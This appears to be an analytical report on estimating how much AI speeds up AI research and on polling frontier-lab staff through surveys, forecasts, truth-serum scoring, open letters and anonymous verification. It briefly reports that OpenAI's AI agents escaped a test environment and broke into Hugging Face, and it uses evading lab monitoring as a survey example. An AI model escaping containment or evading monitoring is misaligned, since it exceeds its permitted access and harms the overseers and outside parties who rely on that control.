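Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated how much faster research would go as a result, though others at METR disagree with the modelling and its conclusion. The simplest version is:

uplift = M^β

Here M is the increase in code output, and β is the share of working time researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is √8 ≈ 2.83, well below eight because, in this model, the other half of the job has not sped up.

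The uplift depends little on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of ideas and experiments, and it stays between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will shift their time away from coding, so they must now be coding extremely fast to have produced eight times as much code. That frees a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they will spend most of their time on it, and a much smaller gain in coding speed explains the same output.

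The quality of the code has a larger effect on Kwa's estimate, which falls to between 2.33 and 2.66 if AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code. In METR's first trial, developers who could use AI wrote roughly 1.83 times as many lines per task. Correcting for the same wordiness at Anthropic would lower the uplift to about two. Researchers may also be writing code because it has become fun. After weighing these points, Kwa settles on a central estimate of about 2.5.

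The staff's fourfold figure isn't impossible on this model. It would be right if AI had also doubled their output on everything besides code, since √(8 × 2) = 4. But in April Anthropic described the acceleration as concentrated in carrying out engineering work, not in research judgement, which makes a doubling of the rest seem unlikely. Greenblatt's formula turns the competing estimates into these rates of progress:

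| Estimate | Uplift | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's guess | 1.55 | 1.18 times |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.44 times |
| Anthropic's March poll | 4 | 1.77 times |
| Needed to double the pace | 5.3 | 2 times |

A pace below twofold is not necessarily reassuring because, as Kwa points out, computing power is tripling every year, which adds to progress but doesn't count towards a threshold for acceleration caused by AI. In Kwa's example, research could be about five times faster in two years before Anthropic's threshold triggered.

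Outsiders can also measure some of this speedup without a lab's help. Epoch AI, a research group, studied OpenAI's public repository for its coding tool Codex. It had AI models estimate how long one experienced engineer would need to reproduce each merged change without AI. A small but growing share of working days produced more than 24 hours of work by this estimate. This measures effort saved, so, as with speed, somebody still has to judge whether the changes were worth making.

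### Did measured progress speed up?

Anthropic's own tests showed its models improving faster at about the same time as the March poll. The company combined hundreds of benchmarks into an index and compared how fast its best models had improved before and after several cut-off dates. With Mythos Preview included, the later rate was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on the cut-off date.

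Anthropic did not think AI had caused the acceleration. It interviewed the people behind the main advances, who confirmed that AI had not helped them significantly. The company acknowledged that these interviews were its most direct evidence but also the hardest to support publicly. It also argued that any help must have come from earlier models, so the result would not count against Mythos Preview. Greenblatt thinks this argument is backwards, because if weaker models had produced a large acceleration, a stronger model should produce more. Claude Opus 4.7 later landed almost exactly on the old trend line, which Zvi takes as a sign that Mythos Preview had jumped ahead because of its size.

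In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic employees also claimed several times that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. The company followed up each claim and found a real contribution that was smaller than it had first seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a method that a person had specified. Anthropic admits that it checked only positive claims, so it would have missed contributions that staff had underrated. Even so, a poll taken a month or two after a model arrives is probably more trustworthy than one taken in the first week.

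Evidence from other labs is mixed. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But the next month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's senior leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported. Given how much a leader's account can differ from the lab's own measurements, it's not surprising that a poll of its staff would be hard to interpret.

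In November, OpenAI published its pretraining loss, which measures how badly a newly trained model predicts text it has not seen. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculates that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. The timing fits the jump in Anthropic's polls, but the falling loss doesn't show how much of the improvement came from AI tools rather than people or computing power. It was also measured at OpenAI, so it can't show whether Anthropic's staff were right.

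Anthropic's staff seem to have been right that AI's help grew sharply in early 2026, but they were probably wrong about how much it helped. Their estimates of the speedup rose from 1.5 times in August 2025 to about two in the small Opus 4.6 survey and four in March 2026, although the questions and samples differed. Over roughly the same period, code output per person rose from 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. The estimates therefore rose alongside code output and did not clearly anticipate its growth.

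Outsiders learned of these results in a different order, because they had to wait for Anthropic to publish them. Anthropic published the March poll within about a month and the eightfold figure for code about two months later. It did not publish the August 2025 survey until December, after it had released two stronger models.

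## Surveys of AI researchers on timelines and risk

Anthropic decides what to ask its staff and when to publish the answers. Outsiders have found it easier to survey AI researchers in general, most of whom work at universities. Some of these surveys reached thousands of people, and the oldest was run in 2016, so we can compare a few of the forecasts with what happened. The surveys also show how much an answer can depend on how the question is worded.

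### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. For the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. They asked most of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked a smaller group the same question about every occupation.

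The 2023 survey was much larger. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote to people who had published in six conferences and journals, offered them $50 each and received 2,778 responses, a 15% response rate. Each respondent gave three points, such as a 10% chance within five years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The dates below are the years in which the average curve reaches 50%.

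| Survey | Responses | Every task | Every occupation | Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 5% |
| 2022 | About 700 | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |

The question about outcomes assumed that machines able to do every task would eventually exist, and gave human extinction as an example of an extremely bad result.

The forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in little more than a year. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate 2019 survey that also gave 2060. The jump came after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which anyone could try. This is disappointing as an early warning, because the researchers changed their minds when the public did. But few of them would have had access to GPT-4 before its release, so the result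 doesn't show that lab staff would have been as slow.

The 2023 respondents also forecast when AI would be capable of 39 specific tasks. They expected it to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's agents solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). Credit for the method is disputed. The forecast was therefore about 24 years too late. This error is unusually large and is weak evidence about the other 38 tasks, but it is serious for anybody who wanted advance notice.

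### How wording moved the answers by decades

The 2023 forecasts for when machines could do every occupation were 69 years later than those for every task, even though a machine that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts differ. People who received the occupation question had first considered truck drivers, surgeons and other specific workers, which may have reminded them of obstacles. They may also have been thinking of when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them not to.

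An even smaller change in wording had a large effect. Half of the respondents named the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that machines could do every task. The other half gave the chance of this happening within 10, 20 and 40 years. These are two ways of describing the same forecast, but the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years and the second group's implied 34. The researchers weighted both versions equally because nobody knows which is more accurate, so the headline date of 2047 partly depends on that choice.

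The estimates of extinction risk are inconsistent too. One group gave a median probability of 5% that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another group gave a median probability of 10% that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI, even though losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. Part of the gap comes from people's preference for round numbers, since the means were closer, at 16% and 19%. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on whether they had seen examples of other unlikely events.

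All this makes any single estimate hard to trust, but a change between two surveys with the same wording is better evidence. Even the version of the 2023 question that drew longer timelines gave 34 years, compared with 37 for both versions combined in 2022, so opinion had shifted. A lab that polls its staff should keep its wording fixed, which Anthropic did not do in its survey on replacing junior researchers. If it has to change a question, it should give the old version to a random half of the respondents for at least one round.

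### Why another survey found only 3%

In March 2026 a team at University College London published results that seem to contradict the AI Impacts surveys. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses collected in June and July 2024. Of the 3,718 people who answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3.4% mentioned existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%).

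The 3.4% is a share of people, whereas the 5% from AI Impacts is a probability. Suppose 100 researchers all believe that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and a 95% chance of flooding the internet with misinformation. All 100 might name misinformation as their main worry. In that case, nobody would answer the open question with extinction, but the median answer to the probability question would still be 5%.

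The result also depends on how the team sorted the answers. They put 4.0% under "alignment and control" and 1.0% under "disempowerment", both of which overlap with what AI Impacts asked about. Combined with existential risk, these categories come to at most 8.4%, which would make them the fourth most common worry. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, argues in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that extinction is a small part of what worries researchers, but concedes that the 3% figure is incomplete.

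The surveys got similar answers to similar questions. In the AI Impacts survey, false information was the scenario that the most respondents (86%) considered a substantial or extreme concern, and disinformation was among the top three harms that the London respondents picked from a list. Both groups were also fairly optimistic. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and in the London survey, 87% thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks.

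O'Donovan and colleagues object that probability questions treat researchers as if they had special access to the future. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey after reading the questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he thinks that asking about extinction this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. This criticism has some merit, because a researcher who has never thought about extinction still has to enter a number, and 5% is a convenient way to say "unlikely, but I'm not sure".

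But an open question about people's biggest worry is a poor way to detect unlikely disasters, because almost everyone has a more ordinary worry to report. If a staff poll uses both kinds of question, as Chan and colleagues recommend, the open one should come first, so that the other questions don't suggest an answer.

### Do lab staff answer differently?

The large surveys found little difference between industry and academia. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in both. Karanam reports that about the same share of each group named existential risk in the London survey. Researchers at companies were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI, and more of them named hype as their main worry (7%, versus 4% at universities). However, "industry" includes thousands of people who have never worked at a frontier lab. People in industry were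 also less likely to answer the AI Impacts survey, and those who did may not be typical.

GovAI's 2023 survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, separated lab staff from other respondents. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts to rate 50 statements about what labs should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of the 51 who replied, 25 worked at labs, 13 in academia and 13 in civil society.

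| Statement | Labs | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 50 | 1.54 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Notify a government body before deploying a powerful model | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Let researchers from other labs examine powerful models first | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

On average, lab staff supported the safety measures more strongly than outsiders did, even though the measures would restrict their own employers. They were less supportive of notifying governments, and also of pausing development when a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities (1.4, compared with 1.9 among everyone else). None of the differences on single statements was statistically significant, so these two results don't establish that lab staff are less supportive of measures that outsiders can enforce. The difference in the overall average was significant, but the test appears to have treated every rating as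 independent, even though each person gave dozens of them.

These 25 people also don't represent lab staff in general, because GovAI chose them for their knowledge of safety and governance. *New Survey* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues) lists the 33 participants who agreed to be named, of whom eleven worked at Google DeepMind and one at Anthropic.

Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sent two questions to about 117 others who worked on long-term AI risk at OpenAI, several research institutes and a grant-making foundation, and 44 replied (Bensinger, 2021, *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*). The median respondent saw a 20% chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. The median was 30% for the future being drastically worse because AI systems did not do what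 the people deploying them intended.

These figures are four to six times the AI Impacts median, but people who expect a disaster are more likely to choose a career preventing one. The question was also broader, since a future can be good and still be drastically worse than it could have been. One respondent answered 50% but said it would be more like 15% on a narrower reading. Bensinger charted the answers by employer but did not calculate an average for each. No respondent gave DeepMind as their affiliation.

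In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of such a loss above 10%. Only 11 of the 19 respondents who fitted that description (58%) did so on the first question. Opinion may have changed after the prediction, but it seems that even people inside a small field can misjudge what their colleagues think.

None of these surveys collected forecasts of the same dated events from both lab staff and outsiders, so they can't show whether working at a lab makes people better forecasters.

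### How well experts forecast AI

Epoch AI reviewed 421 people's forecasts of how AI would develop by the end of 2025. The forecasters had mostly heard of the survey through social media or a newsletter. About three quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and most expected rapid progress.

| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
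| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks, where they could extend an existing trend. They were much less accurate about revenue and public concern, even though they were forecasting only a year ahead.

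The most relevant questions for a staff poll were about OpenAI's own risk ratings. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings went up, so the Brier score is:

((0.6 − 1)² + (0.65 − 1)² + (0.3 − 1)²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

This is slightly worse than answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill. The largest error arose because many forecasters did not expect models to give non-experts meaningful help with biological weapons, and some may have expected OpenAI to avoid reporting it. The people who ran OpenAI's tests were in a much better position to judge both what the models could do and whether OpenAI would report it.

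The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on earlier questions). In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel forecast the longest software task that the best AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In under three weeks, the record had risen by more than 80% of the increase that the median expert expected over eight months.

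Anthropic's employees didn't know what METR would measure, but they had seen an early version of the model attempt long tasks for almost two months before the panel began its forecasts. The panel also had some information, because Anthropic had already published its report on the model.

Expertise alone doesn't seem to be much of an advantage in forecasting. In 2022 the institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for a tournament on threats to humanity. The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute notes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that both groups underestimated AI's progress on three well-known benchmarks.

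General forecasting skill is also becoming easier to obtain through AI. Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots on questions from May to August 2026. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, after leading by 20 points a year earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI had matched superforecasters on its ForecastBench test. Dominus (2026) disputes what that test shows, noting that none of the forecasters on it had reliably beaten the market prices they were given.

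If a bot can forecast public events about as well as a professional, a lab has little reason to ask its staff about them. The value of asking staff must come from what they know privately. A lab could look for that private knowledge by giving bots the same questions, with only public information, and publishing both forecasts. If the bots put the chance of a serious incident at 15% and the staff put it at 60%, either the staff know something the public doesn't or they are making the same mistake as each other.

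### Rewarding honesty when nobody can check the answer

A forecast cannot be given a Brier score until its outcome is known. The median expert on the institute's panel expects artificial general intelligence in 2050, if it arrives this century, and few employees would answer a poll more carefully today for a reward in 2050. The answer to the panel's question depends on whether most panelists will agree that such AI exists. This makes the answer clear, but it also makes the question partly a forecast of the panel's opinions.

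Extinction is even harder to bet on, because a contract that pays out if humanity dies out is worthless to its owner either way. Its price would fall towards zero even if every trader put the chance of extinction at 10%. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute) asks instead about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. That is a clearer event and would leave survivors, but settling bets would probably not be a priority for them.

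*The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) explains that a scoring rule such as the Brier score can give people an incentive to answer honestly when the truth will eventually be known. If it won't be, an organiser can use the Bayesian truth serum, a method Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004 that compares people's answers with their predictions of how others would answer.

Suppose a lab asks its staff, "Do you think our monitoring would miss a model that tried to evade it?"

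1. Each person answers yes or no, and predicts what share of colleagues will say yes.
2. It turns out that 30% say yes. The geometric mean of the predictions is 15%. (For two people who predicted 5% and 45%, it is √(0.05 × 0.45) = 0.15.)
3. Everyone who said yes earns ln(0.30 / 0.15) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, because that answer was twice as common as people had predicted.
4. If everyone predicted exactly 15% yes and 85% no, those who said no earn ln(0.70 / 0.85) ≈ −0.19.
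5. Each person also gets a score for the prediction. It is zero for someone who predicted exactly 30% and −0.07 for someone who predicted 15%.

When both parts count equally, the whole group's scores add up to zero. In this example, 0.3 × 0.69 − 0.7 × 0.19 − 0.07 ≈ 0.

*A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) describes the winning answers as "surprisingly common". The method works because people who try to guess which answer will be surprisingly common usually do best by giving their honest opinion.

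Imagine that the staff initially consider two situations equally likely. Either the monitoring is weak and 40% of them have noticed a problem, or it is sound and only 10% have. An employee who has noticed a problem should now put the chance that the monitoring is weak at 80%, and expect 34% of colleagues to say yes. An employee who hasn't noticed one should put it at 40%, and expect 22%. If everyone else is honest, their expected scores for the yes-or-no answer are:

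| Employee | Says yes | Says no |
|---|---|---|
| Has noticed a problem | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| Has not noticed a problem | −0.33 | 0.02 |

Both do best by telling the truth. The employee who has noticed a problem expects it to be more common than others realise, so answering "yes" looks like the better bet.

#### What can go wrong

This reasoning assumes that the staff start with the same beliefs, update them sensibly and care about their expected score. It also assumes that the group is large, which *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) makes explicit. In a survey of 16 people, one answer changes the result by more than six percentage points, so respondents could noticeably affect their own score.

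The method assumes that people who give the same answer also draw the same conclusion about their colleagues. This is unlikely in a lab, where an engineer might say yes after seeing the monitoring fail and a recruiter might say yes after reading the news. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) rejects the assumption as unrealistic and offers an alternative that still assumes everyone starts with the same beliefs.

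Publishing the results creates another difficulty because, as *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes, the reward for honesty shrinks when people already know how common each answer is. If a lab publishes a figure of 30% every quarter, staff will learn to predict 30%, and a "yes" will score ln(0.30 / 0.30) = 0. The method would therefore work best on new questions, or when opinion has changed since the last poll.

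Collusion is the biggest weakness. Suppose 1,000 employees all agree to say no and to predict that half of their colleagues will say no. Each scores ln(1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.69 for the answer and loses the same amount on the prediction, for a total of zero. An honest group also averages zero, so the colluders lose nothing by lying. If the organiser gives the predictions half as much weight, each colluder scores 0.35, compared with an average of about 0.04 for the honest group in the first example. An employee who breaks the agreement and truthfully says yes would score about −6.2 for that answer.

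This can happen without a conspiracy. If everyone is afraid to say yes and expects colleagues to be afraid too, the scores give nobody a reason to speak up first. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) also warns that when everyone uses a dishonest strategy, it can score at least as well as honesty.

Paying people for their scores would also mean linking each answer to a person, which could frighten staff more than a small reward would motivate them. An outside organisation could hold the list, but the lab might do better to skip the payments and keep the second question. If 30% of staff doubt the monitoring but their colleagues expected only 15% to, a board learns that many people have doubts they aren't discussing.

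## Anonymous letters and surveys of lab staff run by outsiders

If employees fear losing their jobs for answering honestly, a scoring rule won't remove that fear. Since 2024, lab staff and outside groups have tried to get around this fear by gathering opinions outside the company and letting people withhold their names. Three of these efforts were open letters and one is a survey. None was designed to collect forecasts, but they show how willing staff are to speak and how an organiser can check that an anonymous participant is an employee.

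### Three letters and a survey

In June 2024, thirteen people who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that labs hold a lot of non-public information about their systems' abilities and safeguards but have only weak obligations to share it with governments. They asked labs to stop using agreements that forbid criticising them over risks, and to create a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current lab employee to sign by name.

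Employees of Google and OpenAI published *We Will Not Be Divided* in February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. They urged their companies not to let the military use AI for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The letter was about company policy rather than what unreleased models could do, but its organisers explained how they checked anonymous signers and what went wrong.

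*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July, drew far more signatures. The signers wrote that the leading labs believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing this work. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

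The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) invites staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take its survey. The core questions take about five minutes, and an optional extension takes another ten. The survey covers what concerns people might raise, what stops them from speaking up, how their company evaluates concerns and which channels it offers. AIWI plans to publish a report on the results but will not compare or rank companies, so a regulator could not use the report to find out which lab has a problem.

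| Effort | Date | Who took part | What they could express | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to Warn | June 2024 | 13 current and former lab employees | Support for four principles on raising concerns | 7 named, 6 anonymous |
| We Will Not Be Divided | February 2026 | Google and OpenAI staff | Support for limits on military use | Named or anonymous |
| Pacing the Frontier | July 2026 | 1,134 people by the end of the first day | Support for tools to pace AI development | 867 named, 267 anonymous |
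| AIWI's survey | 2026 | Open to staff at six labs | Answers to optional questions about raising concerns | Anonymous |

### Why 1,134 signatures are not a poll

The count for the first day comes from akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a plain-text copy of the public list. Andrew Trask, a privacy researcher, tried to turn the signatures into percentages that evening by dividing them by the number of people on LinkedIn who gave each lab as their employer. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces the result:

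| Employer | Signatures in akrolsmir's copy | Trask's count | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who had signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | – | – | – |
| Others | 18 | – | – | – |
| Total | 1,134 | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4% |

These percentages are rough. Trask's figure for Google staff seems to include only Google DeepMind, but some signers work in other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. Trask also counted signatures by searching the page for each company's name, so a person whose entry includes the name twice is counted twice. A larger problem is that the percentages have no proper denominator, because the organisers never asked a fixed group of employees and nobody knows how many employees saw the statement before it came out.

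Staff also had no way to sign against the statement. About 90% of Anthropic's staff did not sign. Some of them may have disagreed, while others had not heard of the statement, or agreed but never sign petitions. If we assume only that the signers meant it, the share of Anthropic staff who agreed could be anywhere from 9.8% to 100%.

A poll with a known list of invitees gives much tighter limits. Suppose an organiser picks 200 employees at random, 160 reply and 96 of those say yes. If all 40 who didn't reply would have said no, 48% of the 200 agree, and if all 40 would have said yes, 68% do. That range is far more useful than one from 10% to 100%, though the organiser still has to allow for chance in picking the 200.

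#### Signing with the boss

The list opens with executives, including Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the statement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had helped shape the statement's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. An OpenAI engineer who signed was therefore agreeing with the company, whatever private worries prompted them to sign.

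This may explain why so many people used their names. About 76% of the first day's signers did, compared with one of the five current lab employees who signed *A Right to Warn*. Three people who had signed the 2024 letter by name, including Nanda, also signed in 2026, all as employees of Google or Anthropic. The letters differ in too many ways to compare cleanly, but staff seem more willing to speak openly when their employer agrees with them. But dozens of people at both OpenAI and Anthropic stayed anonymous. Some may have feared strangers online or a future employer more than their current employer.

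#### One signature, many opinions

The statement seems deliberately broad. thezvi praises it for separating preparation from an immediate slowdown and for not describing the worst risks in full, because people who disagreed about either point could still sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone, complained that the wording was too soft.

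The signers disagree widely in their comments. At OpenAI alone, Leo Gao wrote that survival requires coordinating to slow the race down, Micah Carroll could imagine an indefinite ban on AI development becoming urgent, and another signer opposed stopping altogether. thezvi concludes that many lab employees expect automated research to accelerate soon and are terrified of what might follow. That is probably true, but the signatures alone can't establish it, since someone who thinks a slowdown will never be needed could still want the tools to exist. A poll could have asked separately how soon staff expect an acceleration and what they want done about it.

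Changes in a signature count are also hard to interpret. The count had reached 1,224 when thezvi wrote about the statement a day later, and the software developer Willison put it at 1,324 in early August. By October there were 394 signers at OpenAI, up from 330 on the first day. A regulator can't tell from these figures whether staff had become more worried or more of them had heard of the statement. The total would probably not fall even if everyone at a lab became less worried, because few people go back to remove their names.

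The statement also came late for an early warning. A week before it, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic had called on 4 June for a coordinated way to pause development. The public already knew much of what was worrying the signers. One of the personal comments also casts some doubt on how far ahead insiders are. Matthew Rahtz, an engineer at Google, wrote that the recent pace of progress had been "a shock" even after three years working on capability evaluations.

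### Three dismissals and the fear of reprisal

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The three replied with an open letter on 8 October. OpenAI responded with an internal memo and, on 9 October, a public statement, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

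OpenAI said publicly that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the company could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. Associated Press reporter Chan (2026) noted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company gave no further details.

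Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to make sure AI systems can still be monitored. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also deny being the source of a leak to the press. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI has repeatedly denied this.

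Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages and the policies. The three probably didn't lose their jobs for signing *Pacing the Frontier*. They had all signed it by name, but so had OpenAI's chief scientist and hundreds of their colleagues.

For a staff poll, what the researchers' former colleagues believe matters more than which account is right. Korbak and colleagues wrote that communications about the firing had made people at OpenAI "afraid to speak", and that everyone there was now guessing what was allowed. The researchers have an obvious interest in this claim, but it is plausible under either account. An employee who accepts OpenAI's version has learned that sharing the wrong thing with an outside safety organisation can end a career. That employee might worry that filling in an outside organisation's questionnaire about unreleased models would count as sharing the wrong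 thing.

Fear would not necessarily make the results look alarming. Imagine a lab with 1,000 staff, of whom 300 doubt that its monitoring works. If 80% of everyone answers a poll, the published figure is 30%. Then the lab dismisses somebody, and only 40% of the doubters answer the next poll, while the others answer as before:

120 / (120 + 560) ≈ 18%

Reported doubts have fallen from 30% to 18%, although nobody has changed their mind. The only visible sign of trouble is the drop in replies from 800 to 680. An organiser should therefore publish the response rate every time and treat a sudden drop as a possible warning.

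A lab could reduce the fear by stating in writing, before the poll opens, which questions staff may answer without breaking its confidentiality rules. Outside pressure may also help. In late October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). But a poll in which the lab can't find out who said what is more reassuring than a promise not to punish people.

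### Proving employment while hiding a name

An outside organiser has to keep out people who don't work at the lab and stop anyone from answering twice. The easiest way to do both is to identify every respondent, which is what anonymous respondents want to avoid.

The organisers of *We Will Not Be Divided* accepted that one reviewer would briefly know the signers' names. The reviewer checked where signers worked using a work email address or a document, and the organisers promised to delete the identifying data within 24 hours. Using a single reviewer limited how many people could leak a name, but signers had to trust that person and could not confirm the deletion. An employer could also find a confirmation sent to a work address, because it passes through the employer's mail system.

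The organisers admitted that one false signature had got through and that some people appeared twice. A few such errors hardly matter in a letter with hundreds of signers, but in a poll reported by team, one false answer among twelve would move the result by about eight percentage points. Deleting signers' details quickly makes duplicates harder to catch, because the organiser can no longer check whether a new anonymous signer has signed before. Storing a scrambled version of each email address would allow that check but would not by itself protect anonymity, because anyone with the staff directory could scramble every address in the same way and look for matches.

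AIWI asks respondents for less and so knows less about them. They don't need to give a name, and they may even leave out which company they work for. AIWI relies on these checks instead:

- It recruits through channels that give it some idea of where respondents work.
- It looks for unusual patterns in how people move through the form.
- It includes trivial questions that only an insider should be able to answer.
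- It removes contradictory answers that suggest bad faith.

These checks would probably stop a casual impostor, but a former employee could pass the trivia questions, and a determined current employee might be able to take the survey several times from different devices. A question that only one team can answer also reveals which team a respondent is on, and an honest employee who gives inconsistent answers because a question confused them may look like an impostor. AIWI would be less open to accusations of bias if it set its rules for removing answers before looking at the results.

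AIWI advertises "no metadata collection" but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. It may mean that it ignores network addresses and looks only at behaviour within the form, which would be reasonable, but nervous employees who read the small print will notice the contradiction. Coventry University's ethics board approved the survey's structure and questions, which should reassure them somewhat.

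#### One-time tokens

Blind signatures, a cryptographic technique that David Chaum proposed in the early 1980s, let employees prove they work at a lab without revealing their names to the pollster or their answers to the lab. Chaum compared the technique to an envelope lined with carbon paper. An employee seals a slip of paper inside. The lab checks who the employee is and signs the outside of the envelope, and the carbon copies the signature onto the slip. The employee later takes out the slip, which the lab has signed without seeing, and uses it as a ticket to the poll.

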